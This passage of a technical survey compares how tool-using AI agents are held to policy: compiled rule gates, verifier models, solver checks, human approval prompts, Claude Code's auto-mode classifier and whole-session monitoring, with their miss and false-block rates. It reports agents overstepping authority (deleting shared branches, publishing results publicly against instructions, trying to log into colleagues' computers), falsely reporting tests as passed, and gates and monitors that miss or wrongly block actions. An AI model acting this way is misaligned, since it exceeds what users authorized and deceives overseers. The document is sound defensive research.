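The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it is as deterministic as the cancellation gate. Across all five gates, 63 of 320 refusals were false. Some false refusals probably do more harm than others. When the read-before-write gate refuses a call, the agent can read the record and repeat the call, but a wrong baggage rule leaves the agent no correct way forward.

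The last column shows the effect of removing one gate and keeping the other four. Only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Reddy and colleagues conclude that this gate accounts for almost all of the improvement. The drop is consistent with the audit, but it was only 2 points, compared with an improvement of 12, and the removal figures have no confidence intervals. The same uncertainty applies to the passenger-count gate, whose removal appeared to help even though all nine of its refusals were correct.

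With GPT-5.2, results got worse on three tasks in which gates fired. Gates that suit one model may therefore block too much for another, so an operator who changes the model has reason to repeat the audit.

### Compiling gates from a written policy

Someone has to write these rules, and a long policy may contain dozens. *NOMOS* is a compiler that turns a policy document into hard gates. Each rule has a type, one or more tools, a condition and the sentence it came from:

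```
type:       forbidden
tools:      update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
```

A "forbidden" rule refuses a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule refuses a call until its condition holds. When information is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore favors preconditions for clauses about consent and authorization. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this" has no effect.

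The compiler works in four passes.

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when [condition]". It runs five times because the model's output varies.
3. RESOLVE checks every candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
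4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of all repairs and rejections.

Only EXTRACT uses a model, which has to choose conditions from a fixed list. The list has 34 conditions for the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, and people wrote the code that evaluates each one. They also prepared two tables, one listing the tools that can make each condition true or false and the other listing the arguments that each condition reads.

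The third pass exists because extracted rules can fail in ways that a person would notice at once. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated. The blocked tools included `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which are the only tools that can authenticate anyone. No retail conversation could have got past its first step. RESOLVE looks up which tools can satisfy the condition and removes them from the set that the rule blocks:

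*T* ← *T* \ Enable[*π*],

where *T* is the set of blocked tools, *π* is the condition and Enable[*π*] is the set of tools that can satisfy it. The repaired rule still requires authentication before everything else.

*NOMOS* counts five structural defects of this kind among the raw candidates.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
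| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can ever satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Defective, of all candidates | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |
| Rules left after merging and voting | 10 | 5 |

The five extraction runs often repeat each other, so one misreading can appear in the table several times. A second test avoids this problem by looking at the final rule sets. *NOMOS* froze a pool of candidates and compiled it with and without the checks. Every rule could work when all the checks were used, but without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not.

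A more capable extraction model made some of the same mistakes. When the team used a commercial frontier model for the airline policy, the checks rejected six of its 91 candidates. They also caught a rule that would have refused every call the agent made, because it required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools and the domain had no tool for authenticating anyone.

RESOLVE checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two of them. If rule A blocks the tool that satisfies rule B, and rule B blocks the tool that satisfies rule A, both rules pass the check but the agent is stuck.

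### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can have no structural defects and still misstate the policy. In the telecom domain, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

To find such errors, *NOMOS* replays the compiled rules over recorded conversations of an agent without gates. For each rule and tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that the agent completed successfully. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), far more than a sensible prohibition should. Applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, the same condition would have refused none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore drop the rule for payment requests and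 keep it for restoring lines.

The replay needs no model calls, because the conversations already exist and the gate is deterministic. But the recorded agent carries on unchanged after a hypothetical refusal, whereas a live agent would change course. The threshold for a warning is also high, at 90%. No airline or retail rule reached it, although the rule requiring confirmation before a new booking would have refused 5 of 6 calls in successful runs. *NOMOS* attributes most refusals of this kind to agents that made a second change on a single "yes" from the customer.

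The replay missed at least one misreading of the policy. The basic-economy rule shown earlier blocks every use of the tool that changes flights, but agents also use that tool to change the cabin, which another clause permits even for basic economy. In a sample of refusals from successful runs, the team found four cabin changes that the rule had wrongly refused. Their separate, handwritten reference rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals in the replay because they contained the same misreading. Agreement between two rule sets is therefore little help in finding errors that both share.

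### What the fall in violations means

*NOMOS* tested the compiled gates on an agent running on Gemma-4-26B, a small open model. It counted violations of the hand-written reference rules among the calls that changed something, such as bookings, cancellations and refunds.

| | Changes executed | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
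| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent executed only a third as many changes, 116 instead of 353. Nearly all of the missing changes correspond to violations, which fell from 234 to 3. Compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that the drop in the violation rate was not due to the agent ceasing to work.

The agent had not become more careful, either. The gate refused 226 attempts, which are not counted in the 116 changes that ran. Adding them back gives 342 attempted changes, close to the original 353. If every refusal was justified, 229 of the 342 attempts (67%) broke a rule, almost the same share as without the gate. This calculation is rough, because an agent may repeat a refused call and some refusals were wrong. Still, the 2.6% covers only changes that reached the booking system, so an operator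 who removed the gate should expect the old rate to return.

The size of the reduction also depends on how one reads the policy. About three-fifths of the airline refusals were for missing customer confirmation, and the gate requires a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%.

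The safe success rate rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if each change needs its own confirmation, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% if one confirmation can cover several changes. The retail figures qualify the null result of Reddy and colleagues. Retail tools do not check whether the customer agreed to a change, and the benchmark's scoring does not detect a skipped confirmation.

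In many airline tasks the right outcome is to refuse the customer, which a gate makes easy, so an agent can succeed at them without changing anything. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, executed 413 changes in 250 episodes without the gate, and 359 of them were violations. With the gate it executed only 28 changes, yet its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 episodes), so at least 89 of those successes involved no change. The gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the gate would help in a service where most customers ask for things they are entitled to.

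Violations that neither rule set describes go undetected. The compiler extracted rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve retail sections. After an audit found two errors that the retail reference rules had missed, the team added rules for them, and the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

### Proved policy code

*NOMOS* checks that a rule can work. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a stronger assurance, a mathematical proof that the policy code meets a specification. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a list of conditions that the function must satisfy. A second stage looks for ambiguities and puts questions to the user, or settles them with default assumptions if no user is available. The system then generates tests and revises the code until it passes them.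 Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove the statement

{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}.

This notation, a Hoare triple, means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the program *p* runs, *C*<sub>post</sub> will hold when it finishes. For the cancellation rule, *C*<sub>post</sub> might be "if the answer is allow, then at least one of the four grounds holds". The proof covers every possible booking, not just the ones someone thought to test. If the proof fails, the verifier's error goes back to the model, which revises the code or the conditions.

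The proof shows that the code satisfies *C*<sub>post</sub>, which a language model also wrote. If the model omitted the requirement that the customer must not have flown any part of the trip, the verifier would still prove that the code satisfies the incomplete rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance depends on a person confirming that the conditions match the intent.

The check can also fail at runtime, because another model call extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data. If a customer falsely claims to have booked three hours ago and the model enters that as the booking age, the proved function will work as specified but allow a cancellation that should be refused. By the strict definition, this is not a hard gate, because it depends on a model's judgment of the facts.

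In tests on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, *VeriGuard* reduced attack success to zero with four models. A simpler guardrail, in which a model judged compliance directly, also reached zero, but it allowed less legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of legitimate tasks under *VeriGuard* and 40.2% under the guardrail. When the team added *VeriGuard*'s components one by one, attack success reached zero before the proof stage, so the benchmark cannot show what the proof contributes to security.

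Proved code also refused legitimate actions. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether a web agent respects rules about what each user may do, *VeriGuard* with GPT-4o caught 99% of the violations, but about 9% of the actions it refused were legitimate.

### Rules checked by a solver

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) write the policy as logical constraints. Before each restricted tool call, GPT-4o reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in values such as the age of the booking. The Z3 solver then checks whether all the constraints can be satisfied if the call goes ahead. If so, the harness executes the call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and gives the agent the smallest set of conflicting constraints. After three failed attempts to replan, control returns to the user.

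The team first tried to translate the airline policy into constraints automatically. When they prompted a model to write the constraints, its code had syntax errors and undefined symbols. When they fed the errors back, the model wrote 50 to 60 lines of valid code but left out many essential rules. A commercial tool, Automated Reasoning in AWS Bedrock, produced about 600 lines. A judge model rated these as covering about 95% of the policy, but many of the rules were too loose to block any action.

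The 24-hour rule shows what "too loose" means. Let *w* stand for "the customer booked within 24 hours" and *c* for "cancellation is allowed". The tool wrote

*w* → *c*.

For a two-week-old booking, *w* is false, and an implication with a false first part is true whatever *c* is. The solver was free to set *c* to true, found no contradiction and permitted the cancellation. People read "you may cancel if you booked within 24 hours" as a restriction, but in logic it only grants a permission. A correct version has to say when cancellation is not allowed, for example

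*c* ↔ *not flown* ∧ (*w* ∨ *airline cancelled* ∨ *business class* ∨ *insurance covers the reason*).

Winston and colleagues ended up reviewing and correcting the constraints by hand. They found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong, so their results come partly from tasks they had used to tune the policy.

A GPT-4.1 agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks four times. Without the solver, about half of the changes it made were invalid. With the solver, the share fell to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall success improved only slightly. Consistency improved more. Between one trial and four, the pass^k score fell by 26% with the solver and by 40% without it. Even an exact solver can let invalid changes through because it reasons only from the constraints and values it receives. Some of the remaining invalid changes may also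 be ordinary mistakes that break no rule.

### Assurance and cost

The three compiled approaches differ in how much work they do in advance and how much at each check. *NOMOS* needed 40 model calls to compile the airline policy and needs none afterwards. Those calls were free on the team's own hardware or cost about a dollar with a commercial model. Its static checks establish that each rule can operate, but they do not check the rule's meaning. *VeriGuard* generates, tests and proves code in advance, and then needs a model call at every check. It gives the strongest assurance about the code, but the proof shows only that the code meets conditions that a person must review. The solver approach needs expert tuning first, then a model call and a solver run for every restricted tool call. The solver, Z3, applies the constraints exactly and can explain a refusal, but it does not establish that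 the constraints match the policy.

Other systems fall elsewhere on this scale. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool and, according to *NOMOS*, relies on generated tests to validate that code. In *interwhen* (2026), a frontier model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves that the checker matches the specification. *Soteria* (2026) expresses the τ²-bench airline policy as 24 logical formulas about the whole sequence of calls, including calls to tools that compute the age of a booking or check whether the customer has flown.

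All of them depend on translating ordinary language into something formal, and a well-formed translation can still be wrong. *Planetarium* (2024) tested this for PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem's starting situation and goal to a computer. Dantas and colleagues report that on this benchmark GPT-4o produced syntactically valid descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model the researchers had trained for the task reached 34.2%. A planner or verifier given a wrong description would still return a confident answer, but about a different problem, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

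Those percentages do not estimate how often a current model would mistranslate an airline policy. GPT-4o is now an old model, the benchmark uses three toy domains such as stacking blocks, and describing a planning problem is a different job from writing a rule. A more relevant measurement comes from AgentSpec, the rule language of triggers and predicates. *NOMOS* cites its results for rules that a model generated for robots and other embodied agents. The rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which means they seldom flagged safe behaviour but missed more than a quarter of the unsafe cases.

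## Verification gates: holding an action until a check passes

Some conditions in the airline's policy have no field in the booking database, such as whether a customer's insurance covers her reason for cancelling. A hard gate must either leave such a condition unchecked or block every call that depends on it. A verification gate can search the conversation or the log of earlier actions for the answer, or refer the question to a person.

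### Conditions that the database cannot settle

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements. A program can check 14 of them from the proposed call alone. Another 10 need a fact from a lookup, such as the fare class, and 19 depend on the conversation. Kang and colleagues conclude that a check on arguments cannot cover the last two groups, which make up two-thirds of the policy. But a hard gate can also read the database, so the 19 are a better measure of how much of the policy needs a verifier.

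The most common difficulty is recognizing whether a customer has confirmed an action. A customer may write "fine, go ahead", "I suppose so" or "yes, but what happens to my bags?", and matching against a list of accepted phrases would misclassify some of these replies.

Requests can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's programming agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and checking the state of either machine could not show which she meant.

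Kang and colleagues put a number on what a check loses when it ignores the history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies, given both. If a check sees only *A* and estimates the chance of compliance, its average squared error is at least

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added when the check doesn't have that history. Suppose an agent sends many identical booking calls, half of them after a clear yes and half without one. Then *p* is always 1 or 0, the first term is zero and the second is 1/4. The check can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to every call, however much computation it uses.

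### A model with a checklist

PolicyGuard places a second language model between the agent and its tools to check actions at runtime. Before deployment, a model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes something. The checklist for booking a flight includes whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer agreed after seeing a full summary.

1. The harness holds every call that would change something and lets read-only calls through.
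2. The verifier receives the call, the written policy, the checklist and the conversation so far, including tool results.
3. It marks each item as met or not met. A required step that never happened counts as not met, and a customer's claim does not establish a fact until a tool result confirms it.
4. It returns a pass or a block. A block comes with one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing.

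Suppose an insured customer has said she is ill but has not yet agreed to the cancellation. The verifier blocks the call and prompts the agent to summarize the cancellation and ask her to confirm it. Once she agrees, the same call passes.

The team used the same model as agent and verifier, so a stronger verifier cannot explain the gains. They ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times. The agent should refuse the customer in 24 tasks and make a permitted change in the other 26. The table counts the tasks that the agent got right in all four trials.

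| Agent and verifier | All 50 tasks, without → with | 24 refusals, without → with | 26 changes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 → 29 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 39 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 → 30 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

Refusals account for 13 of the 15 additional passes. The verifier stopped forbidden changes reliably but did little to help agents complete permitted ones. Tests that pool the three models support an overall gain, although several single-model confidence intervals include zero. PolicyGuard helped GPT 5.4 pass one more task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom domains.

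Compiled guard code from *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* did worse on the same airline tasks, with 26, 29 and 22 passes for the three models. It blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and many of the changes it blocked were legitimate.

To test whether the conversation matters, Kang and colleagues gave a GPT 5.4 verifier the policy and the tool results but removed everything the customer and agent had said. The agent failed all 104 runs of the tasks that needed a change and succeeded in 99% of the runs where it should refuse. Without the conversation, the verifier had no record of the customer's confirmation, so it had to treat every change as unconfirmed. Restoring the conversation raised the success rate on change tasks to 26%, but the verifier still blocked too much when it had the policy text without the checklist.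 Adding the checklist raised the rate to 44%, about the same as without any verifier.

An independent verifier also did better than having the agent review its own proposed changes. When the harness returned each proposed change to GPT 5.4 for review, with the same policy and checklist, the agent passed 25 tasks in all four trials, compared with 29 under PolicyGuard. This is weak evidence because the difference is four tasks and only one model was tested.

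The checklists contain errors. When the team compared the airline checklists with the policy, 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly, eight partially and one not at all. The missing one forbids changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also list one free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of the four in the policy. The verifier also has the original policy, so it may catch such a conflict, but this isn't guaranteed. It checks only tool calls that change something, so an agent can promise a refund in conversation without being checked.

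### A model that follows a workflow

In telecom support, an agent mostly tells customers what to do on their own phones. It can skip the diagnosis and give wrong instructions without proposing any change that a gate could hold. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore compiles the policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the permitted transitions. Ordinary code records how far each of the customer's requests has progressed.

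After each customer message, a verifier model starts at the stored node and judges whether the conversation and tool results satisfy its condition. If they do, it follows the matching edge to the next node. It stops at the first unsatisfied node and tells the agent to carry out that step. A simplified path for a cancellation would be:

identify the customer → read the booking → ask for the reason → decide eligibility → get a yes → authorize `cancel_reservation`

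If the customer gives her name, booking number and reason in one message, the agent still has to look up the booking, because the graph accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results. Her reason and consent can come from what she says.

With GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier, the numbers of tasks passed in all four trials were:

| Domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
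| Airline, 50 tasks | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 22 | 23 | 70 |

The retail differences are not statistically significant. The telecom gain is consistent with the graph helping where order matters, since 54% of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains.

The graph helped much more when combined with a verifier. On a test set of 40 telecom tasks, the unaided agent passed 10 tasks in all four trials, and an agent with the graph in its own prompt passed 13. The agent passed 14 with a verifier that tracked progress from the raw policy text and 27 with a verifier that used the graph.

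PolicyGuide is partly advisory, because it intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message and lets the agent continue if the verifier crashes. On the 24 airline tasks that called for a refusal, GPT 5.4 was right in all four trials on 22 tasks with PolicyGuide and on all 24 with PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues audited 18 failed outcomes and traced 10 to bad guidance from the verifier, which had sent the customer to a human too early. The checks cost about $0.40 per conversation.

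### Fixed questions with probabilities

A verifier that writes out its reasoning is slow and expensive. *Think Before You Act* (2026) replaces it with a decision model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a fixed question and generates no text. Its "Decision Gate" combines those probabilities with ordinary code. A language model compiles the policy in advance into three parts for each tool:

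- a function that computes facts from tool records, such as dates and amounts, and reports any violation they establish;
- yes/no questions about the conversation;
- a rule that combines the answers.

For a cancellation, the function would compute the age of the booking, and one question might be whether the customer explicitly agreed. An answer counts as "no" only if the decision model assigns "yes" a probability of 5% or less. The gate therefore flags the call at 2%, and the agent has to revise it. A call at 20% passes, even though the model's estimate implies that the customer probably did not agree. This threshold keeps false blocks rare but lets more violations through.

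After flagging two proposals, the gate lets the next one through without a check. This keeps a disagreement between agent and verifier from stopping the conversation for good, but it also means an operator cannot rely on the gate to prevent a forbidden payment.

*Think Before You Act* compares each agent with the same model in a plain loop, over three runs of every task. On the telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight models tested, by 16.9 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, went from 74.6% to 82.5%. On the airline tasks, this share rose for four of six models and fell for two. On BFCL, the general test of tool use, it rose for all nine models tested, by between 0.1 and 9.6 points, but five of them solved fewer tasks in at least one of the three runs.

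The telecom version adds a check that stops agents from giving up before trying the required steps. The experiment does not separate this check's effect from that of the gate on changes. As with PolicyGuide, the largest gains came in the domain where agents most often omit steps. On the airline tasks, the gate sent back only about 12 of Opus 4.6's proposals in 150 runs (0.08 per run), so it could have helped or harmed only a few runs.

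### Evidence from recorded events

A programming agent may report that all tests pass when it has not run them, or when it has edited the code since. A rule such as "run the tests before committing" should therefore refer to events that the harness recorded, and ignore what the agent says about them. (To commit is to save a set of changes to the project's history.)

```
on commit(files):
    t = latest test run in the harness's log
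    release if t exists
           and t.command = the project's full test suite
           and t.exit_code = 0
           and t.fingerprint = fingerprint(files)
    otherwise hold, and name the missing condition
```

The exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the contents of the files, so it changes whenever they do. Suppose the agent edits a file, runs the tests successfully, edits the file again and proposes a commit. The current fingerprint differs from the one recorded with the test run, so the gate holds the commit. The agent runs the tests again, they pass, and the gate releases the commit.

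This verifier reads the log and returns the condition that is still unmet. It needs no model, and unlike an outright prohibition, it lets the agent obtain the evidence and try again. It fails when the evidence doesn't prove what it is meant to prove. For example, the tests may not cover the changed code, and an agent that can edit the tests can change what a pass means. An operator therefore has to decide which tests count and who may edit them.

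Model verifiers are less reliable for these conditions. On airline tasks that needed a change, GPT 5.4 without a verifier skipped a lookup the policy required before 33.8% of its changes. PolicyGuard reduced this only to 29.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 14.7% to 4.2%. A program with the right list of lookups could hold every call made after a skipped lookup. Reddy and colleagues' read-before-write gate does this for record lookups, but it also wrongly refuses some calls.

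### Human approval

When neither the log nor a model can settle a question, the harness can refer it to a person. AEGIS, the gateway by Yuan and colleagues, rates the risk of each call. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks those that violate a policy, and marks the remaining high-risk calls as pending. A reviewer sees each pending call's tool name, its arguments and the warning signs AEGIS found, then clicks to allow or block the call. For an airline booking, the arguments would not show whether the customer had agreed, so the reviewer would also have to read the conversation.

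In a test, AEGIS flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" in their conditions. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewers decide.

The capability gate in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* is designed to reduce approval requests, on the argument that people who must approve everything end up approving without looking. It requires approval only for actions that the harness can't undo. A file edit needs no approval because it goes into a buffer that the harness can roll back. An email or a payment does need approval, and no answer within the time limit counts as a refusal. The gate also makes an exception for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. If a trusted reviewer has examined a skill and vouched for a declared list of actions, those actions need no approval, even if they are irreversible.

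Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence for that argument. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

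Anthropic has an interest in this result because the company offers an automated alternative. The testers were also in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Real users might do better for either reason, but they would have to do far better before a prompt for every action became a reliable safeguard. When Claude Code presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but the rate suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

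### Letting a model read and a rule decide

A model verifier can both interpret the conversation and decide what the policy implies. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only for interpretation. The model fills in a form whose fields each have a short list of possible values, such as whether an argument in the call came from the user or an untrusted source. Code fills in the fields it can compute, including whether an earlier request for approval is still open. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on the completed form.

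Applied to cancellation on the ground of insurance, the form and rule might look like this:

```
from the database:  insured   = yes | no
from the model:     reason    = illness | change of plan | other | unclear
                    confirmed = yes | no | unclear

on cancel_reservation(id), if no other ground applies:
    allow if insured = yes and reason = illness and confirmed = yes
    deny otherwise
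```

There are only 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 ways to fill in this form, so a solver can examine all of them before deployment. ActGov uses Z3 to search for a counterexample:

∃ *r*, *v*: Domain(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*).

Here *r* is a completed form, *v* is the verdict, *P* is the set of rules and *A* is a safety requirement, such as "no cancellation without a yes". If Z3 finds a form for which the rules' verdict breaks the requirement, the rules need repair. If it finds none, an administrator can approve the rules for use. Unlike the system of Winston and colleagues, ActGov does not run the solver during the conversation.

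As in *VeriGuard*, the proof does not cover the facts that the model supplies, such as whether "I suppose so" counts as a yes. But dividing the work this way makes errors easier to trace, because the log shows which field was wrong. It also means that hostile text in an email can get an action approved only by changing a particular field, not by arguing that the action is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov made injected instructions succeed less often on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, while agents could still do their tasks.

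### A second check that can only tighten

Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* combines fixed rules with a language model in a dual-mode gate. The rules first return allow, escalate (send to a named person) or deny. The model then examines only the actions that the rules allow, and it can change the verdict to escalate or deny.

In Haryanto's example, an agent recommends spending at a company whose finance chief requires at least six months of cash. The rules check the number of months, while the model checks the proposal against written guidance, such as a warning not to rely on optimistic forecasts when cash is tight. If a proposal satisfies the rule only because it assumes unusually good sales, the model can send it to the finance chief. If the cash would last only five months, the rule blocks the proposal regardless of the agent's explanation.

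If the verdicts are ordered from allow through escalate to deny, the gate returns the stricter of the rules' verdict and the model's. It therefore allows only actions that the rules alone would also have allowed, so adding the model cannot introduce a missed violation, even if someone deceives the model completely. The model can add false blocks, though, and it cannot correct those that the rules cause. A faulty rule like the baggage gate of Reddy and colleagues would block legitimate requests before they reached the model. Haryanto presents the design in a position paper, without an implementation or measurements.

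### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several of its plans in August 2026, a classifier model makes most of those decisions. It doesn't check tools that only read, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. It checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

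The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. One drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. PolicyGuard could not adopt the same restriction, because a customer's "yes" means little without the agent's question.

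The check has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the same model examines the call again with written reasoning and may release it. The second stage can therefore only loosen the first, the opposite of Haryanto's arrangement. Anthropic's published error rates, from tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, show the effect:

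| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 from employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized. The 17% miss rate for these actions is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The same problem arises in the airline example, where the user consents with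 a free-text "yes". Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes it without unacceptable drawbacks.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped six that auto mode allowed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

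Outside testers have also tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs found that none of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against such models without auto mode, so this test could hardly show whether the gate helps.

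BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a less favourable result. In a stress test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (19.8%). The test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it does not estimate the error rate in normal work. Some of the missed actions never reach the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that do. Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

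### Monitoring the whole session

Auto mode judges one action at a time, using earlier messages and calls as context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company found that checking single actions was not enough for a model that works alone for hours or days. During limited internal use, the model sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved. In another case, it published results on a public website even though its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new safeguards.

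One of them is a monitor that reads the entire session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the whole session, rather than a single call, and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether it should continue. Frequent false alarms could make the user less attentive, just as permission prompts do. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

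To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model tried without a good reason to log in to other computers, including some that belonged to the user's colleagues. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. As of 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

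## Missed violations, false blocks and where to set the threshold

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier blocks fewer harmless calls than the fast filter alone, but it misses more overeager actions. The operator of any imperfect verifier has to choose how many false blocks to accept in order to miss fewer violations. Even small error rates add up over the many actions of a task.

### Two error rates and a threshold

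Many verifiers give each proposed action a score *s*, such as a risk rating from 0 to 100. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold *θ*. Two rates describe its mistakes:

- the miss rate, P(*s* < *θ* | the action violates the policy);
- the false-block rate, P(*s* ≥ *θ* | the action complies with the policy).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first rate is a share of violations and the second a share of permitted actions.

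Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work. Ray illustrates this with a synthetic judge. Its scores for permitted actions follow a bell curve around 0, and its scores for violations follow one around 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Some possible thresholds are:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 33% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
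| 0.85 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |

Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Removing the last few misses adds the most false blocks. Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles them.

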